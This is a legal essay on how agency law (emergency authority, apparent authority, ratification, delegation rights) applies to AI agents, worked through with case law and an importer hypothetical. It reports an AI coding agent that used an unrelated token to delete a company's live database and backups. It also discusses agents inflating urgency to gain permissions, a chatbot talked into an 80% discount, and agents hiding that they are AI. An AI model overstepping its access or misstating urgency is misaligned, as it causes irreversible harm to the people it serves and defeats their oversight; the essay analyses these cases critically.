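An agent can't satisfy these conditions merely by deciding that something needs fixing at once. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential problem in a staging environment, where developers test software before customers use it, and decided on its own to fix the problem. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token for PocketOS's cloud account and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the backups were lost with it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

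The agent used a power that only an emergency could have justified, though Brinsa doesn't report that it called the situation one. A credential problem in a test system threatened no substantial loss and could have waited until somebody replied. The live database was outside the agent's task, and PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. The deletion was also not a reasonable way to protect the company's property, since it destroyed some of the most valuable property the company had.

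The agent may well meet the good-faith requirement. Nothing in Brinsa's account suggests that it was serving anyone except PocketOS, and afterwards it wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. The requirement rules out self-serving agents like the London fur sellers, but it offers little protection against an agent that misjudges the situation while trying to help.

### Should AI agents have this power?

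The best argument for giving AI agents emergency authority is that it would prevent losses that almost any owner would pay to avoid. An agent that lets €40,000 of fish thaw because dry ice isn't on its list of approved purchases does worse than an ordinary night watchman would. Justice Story thought that a supercargo, the owner's agent for a ship's cargo, had a duty to act in a similar position, even though he was very young and on his first voyage.

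A separate emergency power might also let owners keep the everyday limits low. Without one, an owner who fears a breakdown may raise the limit on every order to €10,000, which exposes the firm to a much larger loss on ordinary days. An AI agent can produce better evidence than a ship's master could, because its log can record when it read the sensor, whom it called and how long it waited, so a reviewer wouldn't have to rely on its recollection.

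One argument against emergency authority is that an agent has many more chances than a person to see an emergency where there is none. A master might face a few real emergencies in a career, but an agent that checks a cold store every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year. If it wrongly sees an emergency once in 100,000 checks, each store will have about one false emergency a year, and 1,000 stores will have nearly three a day. Many agents may also make the same mistake at once, because their stores could use the same AI model and the same brand of sensor. If a faulty sensor update made all 1,000 agents order a €6,000 repair, they would commit €6 million in one night. A thousand human managers would probably not all make that mistake, because some would check the store in person.

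People could also fake emergencies. The buyer offering €25,000 for the importer's stock stands to gain €15,000 if the agent believes the store has failed, so they have good reason to tamper with a sensor or send a convincing email posing as an engineer. False urgency was one of the pressures that led agents to overstep in AuthorizationBench.

The agent itself is another source of doubtful emergencies. If its training rewarded finished tasks, it may learn to describe obstacles as urgent because doing so gets it more permissions, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. It might also cause an emergency. For example, it might fail to renew an electricity contract while the owner is ashore, then ask for extra powers when the supply stops.

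Human agents have a reason to be careful about claiming necessity, since whoever gets it wrong usually pays. The railway company paid for the tomatoes, and the fur sellers lost in court. Judges can therefore leave some discretion to a captain or a stationmaster. An AI agent can't pay, so reviewing its act afterwards does much less to restrain it. If the agent has sold the fish, the importer may also be unable to recover the money from anyone.

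This seems a strong reason not to give AI agents the open-ended power that section 47 gives people. It is a weaker reason to refuse them any emergency power, since dry ice is a small purchase and most of the damage in these examples comes from large purchases, sales and deletions.

### A limited emergency power

The Salvage Convention suggests a middle course. It gives masters clear authority to make one kind of contract, for salvage, rather than a broad power that depends on the facts of each case. Salvage is also unusually suited to this because, under the standard form, salvors generally earn nothing unless they save something, and an arbitrator sets the price afterwards, so a frightened master can't agree to a ruinous price. An owner could do something similar by naming a refrigeration firm in advance and agreeing on its emergency rates.

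The importer's owner might add these terms to the mandate:

| Term | Emergency clause |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two separate thermometers show the cold store above −15°C for 30 minutes |
| Contact | Call the owner and the accountant, and wait as long as the stock safely allows |
| Permitted acts | Buy dry ice, rent refrigerated space, or have an engineer inspect the store |
| Ceiling | €1,000 for the whole voyage |
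| Notice | Tell both people at once what happened, what the agent bought and what it will cost |
| End | When either person can answer, when the store is cold again, or after 24 hours |
| Excluded | Selling stock, deleting anything, and using or seeking access that the mandate doesn't provide |

Emergency authority exists for events that nobody foresaw, since an owner who can list an event can simply give permission for it. In a sense, the clause is just ordinary authority with a condition attached, but it can cover many unforeseen events if the condition is a threatened loss rather than a list of causes. A power cut, a jammed door and a broken compressor all raise the temperature, so the owner doesn't have to think of each one. A temperature trigger won't cover a supplier's recall of contaminated prawns, which are just as cold as safe ones. The owner can add a few more losses to the list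 but has to accept that some will be missing.

The payment software should read the thermometers itself. If it relied on the agent's report, the agent could unlock the money by announcing an emergency, and so could anyone who fooled the agent. Many hospitals have a similar arrangement for patient records, called "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor override the usual restrictions in an emergency but records the access for later review. This works partly because doctors care about their jobs, so an owner copying it for software needs to put more of the checks before the act. A clause that excludes deletion is also of little use if the systems still hold a token that allows it. PocketOS had written rules, but as Brinsa notes, its systems also held a token that could delete live data without a second step.

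Limiting the agent to protective and reversible acts costs the most when a human could lawfully sell. If the failure were real, ice, storage and repair were all unavailable, and nobody answered, refusing the sale would cost the importer an expected €17,000. An owner might accept that loss because it would occur only if several things went wrong on the same night, whereas a power to sell would be worth exploiting on any night. Owners of fresh fish or cut flowers may need a quick sale far more often, so they could reasonably allow sales above a minimum price to buyers they have named.

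An action could count as reversible if the owner will still have all the important choices in the morning. Having an engineer inspect the compressor meets this test, but letting the engineer dismantle it may not, even if the bill is less than €1,000.

The ceiling has to cover the whole voyage, because an agent allowed €1,000 per emergency has an incentive to find a second emergency. The ceiling also limits the damage from a shared fault. If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example each bought €900 of ice on the same night, they would waste €900,000 instead of €6 million. That is still a large loss, so a company running many agents would want to pause emergency spending when an implausible number of stores fail at once.

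The agent should give notice before the purchase if there is time, as in German law, and otherwise immediately afterward. It can buy the ice without waiting for a reply, because the notice isn't a request for permission. The notice should reach someone who can act on it, such as the accountant, who could cancel the delivery. A message that only the owner at sea will see, on day ten, would record the purchase but arrive too late to be a safeguard.

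The power should end as soon as contact becomes possible, even if the owner hasn't written back. In the *Hamburg* case, the master's authority depended on the cargo owners having no means to express their wishes, and an owner whose ship has come back into range has the means. From then on, the agent should ask before buying anything else. It shouldn't cancel ice that is already on its way, though, because the stock would thaw before the owner replied.

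## Apparent authority and the people an agent deals with

The firm that sells dry ice to the importer's agent can't see the owner's emergency clause, and the buyer offering €25,000 for the stock can't see the €5,000 limit. Each has to decide whether to trust a message from the importer's email account. If the agent had no permission, either the importer must honor a deal it didn't want or the outsider must give up a deal that looked sound. Courts usually decide which by asking whether the agent had apparent authority.

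### What the principal has to have done

Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent has permission and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations." An agent therefore can't give itself authority by claiming to have it. If the importer's agent tells the buyer that it may sell everything in the cold store, the buyer can't rely on that claim alone, because it comes from the agent and not the importer.

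The leading English case is *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). A property developer named Kapoor ran a company that he and a partner had formed to buy and resell an estate. The board never appointed him managing director, but it knew he was acting as if it had and let him continue. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them on the ground that he had lacked authority, but the Court of Appeal ordered it to pay.

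Lord Justice Diplock gave four conditions for holding a company to a contract like this. Someone must have represented to the third party that the agent could make contracts of that kind, and that person must have had actual authority over that side of the business. The third party must have relied on the representation. The company's constitution must have allowed the contract and the delegation, though later legislation has largely removed this condition. The representation can be made through conduct, as it was when the directors let Kapoor act as managing director.

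In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), an English court came close to accepting an agent's own word as proof of his authority. A bank's manager in Manchester had told a customer that he couldn't approve a loan facility, but later wrote, falsely, that head office had approved it. The court held the bank to his letter because a customer would expect someone in his position to pass on head office's decisions. An AI agent that handles a firm's correspondence is in a similar position. If it writes that the owner has approved a sale, the buyer could argue that reporting the owner's decisions is part of its job.

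### A principal nobody knew about

*Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2003) recounts *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), in which brewers took over a beer-house in Stockton-on-Tees and kept its former owner, Humble, as manager. His name stayed on the license and over the door. The brewers forbade him to buy anything except bottled ales and mineral waters, but for years he bought cigars and Bovril on credit from a seller who thought he owned the business. The court made the brewers pay £22 12s. 6d., even though they had made no representations to anyone about Humble's authority.

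Diplock's conditions can't explain this result, since the seller didn't know the brewers existed. In 1958 the Restatement (Second) called the idea behind it "inherent agency power," meaning power that comes from the agency relationship itself. The Restatement (Third) abandoned the term. Crespi (2005), in *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority*, explains that courts had trouble telling inherent from apparent authority, especially when a principal gave an agent a job that usually carries more authority than the principal had granted. Some scholars also feared that courts would use the idea to make principals liable for unauthorized contracts as broadly as employers are for their employees' accidents.

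Crespi supported the change and thought it wouldn't alter the results in the main kinds of cases, but he warned that courts could stretch the replacement rules just as far. One of those rules, section 2.06, prevents a hidden principal from relying on secret instructions that give an agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably expect it to have if the principal were known, so the brewers would probably still have to pay.

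Inherent power depends on knowing what an agent of a particular kind usually does, which makes it hard to use to hold firms to whatever their AI agents agree to. People in Stockton knew what a beer-house manager usually buys, but an "AI operations assistant" might order stationery at one firm and negotiate leases at another.

### Who could have prevented the mistake

Rasmusen, an economist, thinks that judges in these cases usually reach sensible results by common sense and then look for a doctrine to fit them. He suggests the underlying principle is that the loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the mistake at the lowest cost. He leaves aside making the agent pay because agents often don't have the money, a reason that always applies to AI agents.

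In his model, the agent orders the wrong thing with probability *f*(*c*ₚ, *c*ₜ), where *c*ₚ is what the principal spends on care and *c*ₜ is what the third party spends. More care by either makes a mistake less likely, but each extra euro helps less than the one before. If a mistake wastes *X*, the expected total cost to minimize is *c*ₚ + *c*ₜ + *f*(*c*ₚ, *c*ₜ)*X*. Either party should spend another euro on care only if it cuts the expected loss by more than a euro.

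The principal can choose, instruct and monitor the agent. The third party has the advantage of being present when the agent makes the contract, so it can notice a gross error, ask about the agent's instructions or contact the principal.

Suppose the importer's agent orders a made-to-measure door for the cold store. If 2% of such orders have the wrong dimensions, a wrong door wastes €5,000, and a €10 phone call from the seller would catch nine errors out of ten, the call saves an expected €90, so the seller should make it. For a €40 carton of packing tape with the same error rate, the call would save an expected 72 cents, so the seller should send the tape without calling. The importer can prevent bad tape orders more cheaply with one rule in its payment software. Similarly, the brewers in *Watteau* could have painted their own name over the pub door, while the seller would have had to ask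 every publican whether they secretly worked for someone else.

If the importer sold its stock too cheaply, most of the €15,000 it lost would go to the buyer, unlike the loss from a wasted door. But a rule that always let buyers keep such bargains would still be wasteful, because people would spend time looking for agents they could talk into bad deals, and firms would spend money keeping them out.

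### An email address and a payment card

By giving its agent an email address, the importer represents that messages from that address come from the firm. An address that begins with "purchasing" also suggests that the agent buys things, and a firm's only contact address might suggest that the agent handles almost anything. A payment card shows a seller that the bank will pay, but not that anyone at the firm wanted the purchase.

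Together, the address, the card and a history of paid orders are good evidence that the agent can make ordinary purchases. A fish importer might well need ice, so the dry ice firm could reasonably rely on this evidence for a €900 order, even though the owner's private list of suppliers left the firm out. The same evidence gives a buyer almost no reason to think the agent can sell the whole stock.

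It would be odd to let a firm escape routine orders by pointing out that its own agent was unreliable, even though a seller that knows it is dealing with an AI agent might reasonably expect more mistakes. The firm chose the agent and can limit the agent's card, while a seller of packing tape can do very little to prevent mistakes.

The law is less clear about what the agent writes about itself. Suppose its emails end with "Head of Trading." If the owner wrote that title, it is the owner's representation. If the model made it up, then under section 2.03 the buyer probably can't rely on it, but the buyer can't tell who wrote it. And if the software is only a tool, as a comment to the Restatement holds, one could argue that the owner wrote every word, as if on a typewriter. The rule against agents vouching for themselves then wouldn't apply, because there would be no separate agent.

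### Promises made by chatbots

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) avoided this problem. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could fly first and claim the discounted fare afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal awarded him damages for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and he had reasonably relied on them.

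The tribunal in *Moffatt* therefore didn't decide that the chatbot had apparent authority to grant discounts. Contract and misrepresentation claims can lead to different awards. A contract claim gives the customer what the chatbot promised, while a misrepresentation claim aims to put the customer where he would have been without the false statement. If a chatbot promised a €1,000 refund and the customer spent €50 because of it, the contract claim might be worth €1,000 and the misrepresentation claim only €50. Moffatt was awarded the difference between the fare he paid and the discounted fare, so the type of claim hardly mattered to him.

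In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, published at Syracuse University, Hinojosa argues that courts should apply apparent authority to chatbots because businesses choose to deploy them, set their procedures and can monitor them, while customers can't tell which promises are authorized. Hinojosa also wouldn't let a standard disclaimer protect the business. The argument is mostly convincing for answers like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave, which sounded like ordinary customer service.

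It is less convincing for the dispute that opens the article. According to a Reddit post from February 2026, a customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep increasing it. The chatbot eventually produced a code for 80% off, but the ordering system rejected it. The customer still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

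A customer who has spent an hour bargaining a chatbot up to an 80% discount has good reason to doubt that the owner would agree, and the rejection of the code should have confirmed it. The customer was also the one who could most easily have avoided the dispute, since an email to the owner would have settled the question. The owner would find it much harder to disown a 10% code that the chatbot offered in the first minute and the checkout accepted. A disclaimer that "this chat can't change prices" is a clear statement from the principal about what the chatbot may do, while "this chat may contain errors" gives a customer very little information.

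### Rules for automated contracts

Statutes on electronic contracts generally treat software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. According to an official comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine." Another comment leaves courts to adapt the definitions to future programs that act autonomously. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent took part in it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound."

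This doesn't settle what a court should do when the program does something its user never expected. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo some mistakes. If you order 100 cases instead of 10 from a seller's website that gave you no chance to correct the error, you can cancel by promptly notifying the seller and returning the goods unused. But that rule covers a person's mistake in dealing with someone else's program, and the importer's problem is with its own program.

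The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed unexpected acts in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only where a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on the action if, in light of all the circumstances, the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

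The timing of that knowledge can matter a great deal. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the majority held that it had no right to. They looked mainly at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program, and he had not set out to exploit a mistake. The dissenting judge thought that anyone who saw the trades would have recognized at once that something had gone badly wrong. On the dissent's view, a buyer whose own software bargained with the importer's agent would lose a deal struck at an obviously mistaken price once a person looked at it.

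Apparent authority and Article 8 depend on similar facts but have different defaults. Under apparent authority, the buyer needs a reason, traceable to the importer, to believe that the agent may sell. Under Article 8, the sale stands unless the importer couldn't have expected it and the buyer should have realized this. If the buyer has no indication either way, the sale therefore stands only under Article 8.

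### Checking when nobody answers

Emailing back to ask whether the owner approves is nearly useless if the same agent reads the question and writes the answer. A buyer who is unsure needs to reach someone through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as the accountant's phone number from the firm's website. If nobody answers, the buyer can wait, make the contract conditional on approval or take the risk. The owner's absence doesn't give the agent any more apparent authority, because being hard to reach isn't a representation that the agent may do as it likes.

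A signed mandate that the other side's software can check would make much of this unnecessary. The mandate is a manifestation by the principal, so a supplier that sees "€5,000 per order" can rely on it for €4,500 of fish, even if the owner privately told the agent to stop at €3,000. It also narrows reliance, because the repair firm couldn't read the same limit and then claim it believed the agent could spend €6,000.

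A limit that the owner keeps private has no such effect on outsiders. But if checking an agent's mandate becomes quick and normal, a seller that skips the check will find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. In Rasmusen's terms, the cost of the seller's care would fall from a €10 phone call to almost nothing, which would make the check worthwhile even for an order of packing tape. That argument doesn't extend to small shops without the software, at least until their ordinary payment systems do the checking.

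A seller shown a mandate with a €5,000 limit may raise its quote to €4,990. A better system would take a proposed order and return only a yes or no on whether the mandate covers it.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act offers a partial model for paper documents. Someone who accepts a notarized power in good faith can generally rely on it unless they actually know that it has ended or that the agent is exceeding it. They can also ask the agent to certify facts about the principal under penalty of perjury. An AI agent's certification would give much less assurance, because nobody can prosecute software for perjury.

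### Authority that lingers

Third parties often don't hear when an agent loses its authority. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. In Rasmusen's example, a firm's head office tells a customer that the firm's sales manager can sell flour without confirmation, then withdraws the manager's authority without telling the customer. The customer can still hold the firm to the manager's next sale.

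Apparent authority can continue when a principal is too ill to withdraw it. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a man had led a tradesman to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. He became insane, and she kept ordering from the tradesman. When the husband recovered, he refused to pay, but the Court of Appeal held him liable because the tradesman hadn't known about the insanity and had no reason to think her authority had changed.

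The importer would likewise have to pay for the Friday fish order unless the supplier knew that the cold store had failed. The agent loses its actual authority to place the order when it reads about the failure, but the supplier sees only the usual order from the usual address. The retired teacher's gym could probably also keep the fees her agent paid after her death, but not those paid after her son wrote to the gym.

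An owner can prevent most lingering authority by telling regular suppliers when the agent's mandate ends, or by showing them a mandate with an expiry date. If the mandate expires at noon on day ten, a supplier that has seen the date can't reasonably fill new orders after that without asking whether the agent still has authority. An owner who cancels the mandate early has to tell the suppliers. Switching off the agent isn't enough if someone else could still use its email account.

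### Whether the buyer keeps the stock

Suppose the importer's agent accepts the €25,000 offer with a one-line email from the purchasing address, although dry ice is available and the accountant hasn't answered. The agent has no actual authority for this sale, and the importer has shown the buyer only that the agent buys fish. Selling an entire stock for 62.5% of its value is a large and unusual deal for a purchasing agent, and the buyer could have asked for the mandate or rung the office in the morning. The buyer should therefore lose. The importer can refuse to deliver, or claim the stock back if the lorry has already left, and the buyer gets its €25,000 back.

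A buyer who knew about the broken store would understand the low price, since thawing fish has to be sold quickly. But that buyer would also know that the agent was handling an emergency outside its normal work, which is a reason to check.

Article 8 would probably lead to the same result, though less clearly. The importer would have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected its agent to sell the stock. The buyer could reply that the owner gave the agent an open email account and left for ten days, even though everyone knows that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. The best response is that an owner may expect mistakes in general without expecting this one. That response would be stronger if the owner had told the buyer in advance that the agent couldn't sell.

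Two changes to the facts would let the buyer keep the stock. If the importer had regularly let the agent sell large lots from that address, and had delivered them, the buyer could rely on that practice. And if the repair, the ice and other storage were all unavailable and nobody could be reached, the sale might fall within emergency authority. Emergency authority is actual authority, so the buyer's belief wouldn't matter.

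### Refusing to deal with an agent

The opposite problem arises when the agent has its principal's permission but the outsider won't deal with it. Shops are normally free to choose their customers, and they can usually refuse to deal through an agent. Powers of attorney are a partial exception. Banks turned away valid ones so often that the Uniform Power of Attorney Act lets a court order anyone who unjustifiably refuses a notarized power to accept it and pay the legal costs. The Act doesn't cover powers given to software.

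Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have disputed this since 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in its user's Amazon account. Kaba (2025) wrote in Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had refused to operate transparently in Amazon's store. CX Dive reported that Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Perplexity answered that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor, to have an assistant."

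Amazon sued Perplexity for computer fraud, and in March 2026 a district court ordered the company to stop its AI shopping assistant from accessing Amazon, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon suspended the order and threw it out on August 4. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person," so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

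The ruling depended partly on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. A court could rule differently on a service that logged in to Amazon from its own servers, as an agent might have to if it worked while its owner's laptop was closed. The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

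Amazon has since turned to those terms. On September 10 the appeals court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and notified users that an unauthorized AI agent violates the conditions they agreed to. Amazon complains, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it can't see people's passwords.

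The August ruling may expose users to legal claims, because if they are the ones visiting the site, they are also breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asked whether Amazon could now pursue users instead. An agent that visits a hundred sites overnight could break a hundred sets of terms that its principal has never read. The principal's permission is no defense, because the principal can't delegate a right they don't have.

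Two papers from July 2026 argue that users should have such a right. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose a strong presumption that anyone entitled to use a service can use it through an authenticated agent. They argue that the agent only exercises a right the user already has. In return, agents should identify themselves and their principals. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available.

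A platform could reply that it never offered a right the user could delegate. A gym membership doesn't let you send a friend, and Amazon may have priced its service on the assumption that a person sees the page. This argument is stronger when it matters who uses the service than when an agent pays the listed price for a box of gloves.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, approach the question through bargaining. If the platform can block an agent at will, it can wait until the user and the agent's developer have invested and then demand a share. The user and developer expect this, so they invest too little. If the user instead has an absolute right to delegate, the developer may ignore the fraud, congestion and loss of privacy that others suffer. Zhang and Xu favor requiring platforms to admit agents certified as safe, revocable and open to audit, while letting them refuse the rest.

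In a simplified version, a shopping agent costs €70 to build and produces €90 of value. It also causes €30 of harm to others, which the developer can cut to €5 by spending another €5 on safety. Zhang and Xu divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. If the platform has a veto, the user, developer and platform are all essential, so each gets €30. The user and developer together get €60, which is less than the agent costs, so they don't build it. If users have an absolute right to delegate, the user and developer get the whole €90. They build the agent but skip the safety work, leaving society €10 worse off. If they get access only by doing the safety work, they spend €75 to earn €90, and society gains €10.

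The result depends on the numbers, and Zhang and Xu likewise present their simulations as illustrations. It also depends on who certifies the agents. A platform that certified its rivals' agents would still have a veto in practice.

The case for a right to delegate is strongest when the principal is away. Someone at home can do their own shopping if a site blocks their agent, but the importer's owner can't log in from sea to order Friday's fish. Requiring agents to identify themselves also seems fair, because a seller that thinks it is dealing with a person won't ask for a mandate. If an agent hides that it is an AI, its principal shouldn't be able to complain later that the seller didn't check its mandate.

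## Ratification after the act

Ratification is the principal's later approval of an unauthorized act. For example, a principal might ratify an unauthorized deal because they still want it. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, ratification gives the act the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it.

Suppose the importer's owner comes ashore on day ten and finds a report listing 900 actions, nearly all routine. On the night the cold store failed, the agent couldn't reach anyone and emailed a repair firm, which fixed the compressor and sent a €6,000 invoice that is still unpaid. The next day the agent accepted the firm's three-year maintenance plan, which nobody had asked for. The first month is free and the other 35 cost €150 each, or €5,250 in total.

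Dry ice was available that night, so the repair could have waited. It therefore fell outside emergency authority and needs the owner's ratification. The owner has to decide whether to ratify each of the two contracts.

### What ratification requires

Sections 4.01 to 4.07 set the conditions for ratification. The principal must know the material facts and assent, either in words or through conduct that makes it reasonable to assume assent. The agent must have acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf. The principal must also ratify the act before doing so would be unfair to other people.

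DeMott, in *Ratification*, traces the doctrine to two aims that sometimes conflict. Ratification should express the principal's real consent without being unfair to the third party, who has already committed to the deal. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, since the principal decides later, with newer information. Suppose an agent agrees, without authority, to buy €10,000 of prawns, and by day ten they are equally likely to be worth €11,000 or €9,000. A principal who ratifies only when the price has risen gains €500 on average at the supplier's expense.

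Under Section 4.07, the owner cannot ratify only the attractive parts of a transaction. If the repair and the maintenance plan are separate contracts, the owner can accept the first and refuse the second. If the firm took €500 off the repair in return for the plan, they are probably one bargain, and the owner must accept both or neither. Ratifying a contract also makes the owner responsible for how the agent obtained it. If the agent got a low price by falsely telling the firm that the importer had ten cold stores, an owner who ratifies takes on the legal consequences of that statement.

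Section 4.04 requires the owner to have legal capacity when ratifying. American law doesn't require that they also had it when the agent acted, so an owner who was unconscious on day four could approve the repair after recovering. DeMott notes that English law requires capacity at both times. That rule seems hard to justify here, since it would let the repair firm back out of a deal it made willingly, even though the recovered owner wants it.

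### Approval that dates back

Ratification works retroactively, which can produce odd results. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert wrote to a company on December 8, 1886, offering to lease some premises. Six days later a director accepted in the company's name, without authority. Lambert withdrew the offer on January 13, and the board approved the director's acceptance later that month. The English Court of Appeal held Lambert to the lease because the board's approval took effect from the date of the director's acceptance, when the offer was still open.

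*The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, a 1941 article in the Canadian Bar Review, collects criticisms of the decision. Lord Justice Fry wrote that a stranger's intervention could leave someone with neither a contract nor the right to withdraw an offer. A judge bound by the decision objected that people in Lambert's position would be freer to withdraw an offer made directly to the company. Justice Isaacs of the High Court of Australia said in a 1925 dissent that *Bolton* was not good law.

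English courts have since limited the rule. The principal must ratify within a reasonable time, and the agent and the third party can agree to cancel the deal before the principal ratifies it. If the agent accepts "subject to approval," the third party can withdraw until the principal approves. American law lets the third party withdraw at any time before ratification, even without such a condition. If the repair firm withdrew from its cheap maintenance plan on day eight and the owner approved the plan on day ten, an American court would release the firm, but an English court might hold it to the plan.

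Retroactive approval also can't take away rights that other people have acquired in the meantime. In *Bird v Brown* (1850), a seller had the right to stop goods on their way to a bankrupt buyer, but the person who gave notice on the seller's behalf had no authority to do so. The seller approved the notice only after the goods had arrived and the people administering the buyer's bankruptcy had demanded them. This was too late, because the goods already belonged to the bankrupt estate.

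Fixed deadlines have the same effect. In *Dibbins v Dibbins* (1896), a surviving business partner had three months to buy the dead partner's share. A solicitor gave notice in time but without valid authority, and the court held that approval after the three months couldn't make the notice valid. Likewise, if the importer's agent renewed a warehouse lease on day seven and the option expired on day eight, the owner couldn't ratify the renewal on day ten. Ratification is therefore least dependable when the principal has been away a long time, since more deadlines will have passed.

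### Whose act was it?

A principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it claimed to be acting for someone else. In the House of Lords' *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* (1901), a merchant had authority to buy wheat jointly for himself and a firm, up to a set price. He bought at a higher price in his own name, without telling the seller about the firm. The firm approved the purchase but later refused the wheat. The seller sued the firm and lost, because the merchant hadn't claimed to be buying for anyone else. Lord Shand objected to making a contract depend on "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor."

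Section 4.03 of the Restatement is broader because it covers someone who "acted or purported to act" as an agent, so a principal whom the agent never mentioned can still ratify. DeMott explains that the choice to ratify should belong to the principal, even an undisclosed one.

The American rule still has limits, as the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) illustrates. AC Referral, a marketing company, sent unlawful text messages advertising loans. A recipient sued three lenders and two intermediaries, arguing that they had ratified the messages by accepting the resulting customers. AC Referral had no contract with the lenders or one of the intermediaries, and hadn't heard of them before the lawsuit. Because it was not their agent and had not claimed to be, they had nothing to ratify. The other intermediary, Click Media, had hired AC Referral, but was not liable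 because it did not know that AC Referral was sending unlawful messages.

An AI agent fits this rule awkwardly. Section 4.01 describes an act "done by another," and if software is only a tool, there is no other person. On that view, the importer itself emailed the repair firm and may already have a contract, whether or not the owner approves, unless the firm should have realized that something had gone wrong. If there is no contract, the owner and the firm can make one on the same terms, but only if the firm is still willing.

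Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, suggests that ratification may be relevant under Indian law when an AI agent buys shares without permission and its user knowingly takes the benefit. But Patel warns that relying on ratification too much would leave companies unsure whether an AI agent's deals were binding. Applying the ratification rule to AI agents by analogy seems sensible, because an agent that writes "I am ordering this for the importer" in an email does what section 4.03 requires, even if it is not a legal person.

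Software that logs in as the owner is a harder case because it passes for the principal. The nearest human equivalent is a forged signature. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972), a husband signed his wife's name to a loan secured on her property. The California Supreme Court held that a person can ratify a forgery of their own signature. An English court had ruled otherwise in 1871, reasoning that a forged signature has no effect. An AI agent that identifies itself and its principal avoids this problem.

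### Knowing what the agent did

Under section 4.06, a principal who approves an act without knowing the material facts isn't bound, unless they realized they lacked those facts and approved anyway. The importer's owner knows only what the agent has written. Reading 900 entries at ten seconds each would take two and a half hours. Reading 30 at random would give the owner a one-in-thirty chance of seeing the maintenance plan. Sorting by amount wouldn't help either, because the plan is in its free month and has cost nothing so far.

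If an agent's report opens with "900 actions completed, all routine" and the owner clicks "approve all," the owner hasn't ratified any actions outside the agent's mandate, because the report hid them. But an owner who does the same when the report opens with "898 routine actions, 2 outside your mandate" has knowingly taken a risk, even without looking at the two. An English court reached this second result in 1856, when a principal wrote that he didn't know what his agent had agreed to but must support him in all he had done.

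The Ninth Circuit explains that a principal takes the risk if they know facts that would make a reasonable person investigate but ratify without doing so. In a Restatement example, an agent buys a chandelier taken from an old building. If the principal knows where it came from and approves the purchase without an inspection, they can't complain later that it needs rewiring. Click Media knew only that AC Referral was using text messages for marketing, which was common and gave it no reason to suspect illegality. Similarly, a line reading "confirmed terms with supplier" gives a fish importer no reason to investigate, but a contract with a refrigeration firm should.

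Courts differ on how much a principal must know to ratify an agent's act. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914), a business knew that its agent had made a contract but didn't know all the terms, and accepted some of the benefits. The court held the business to the whole contract.

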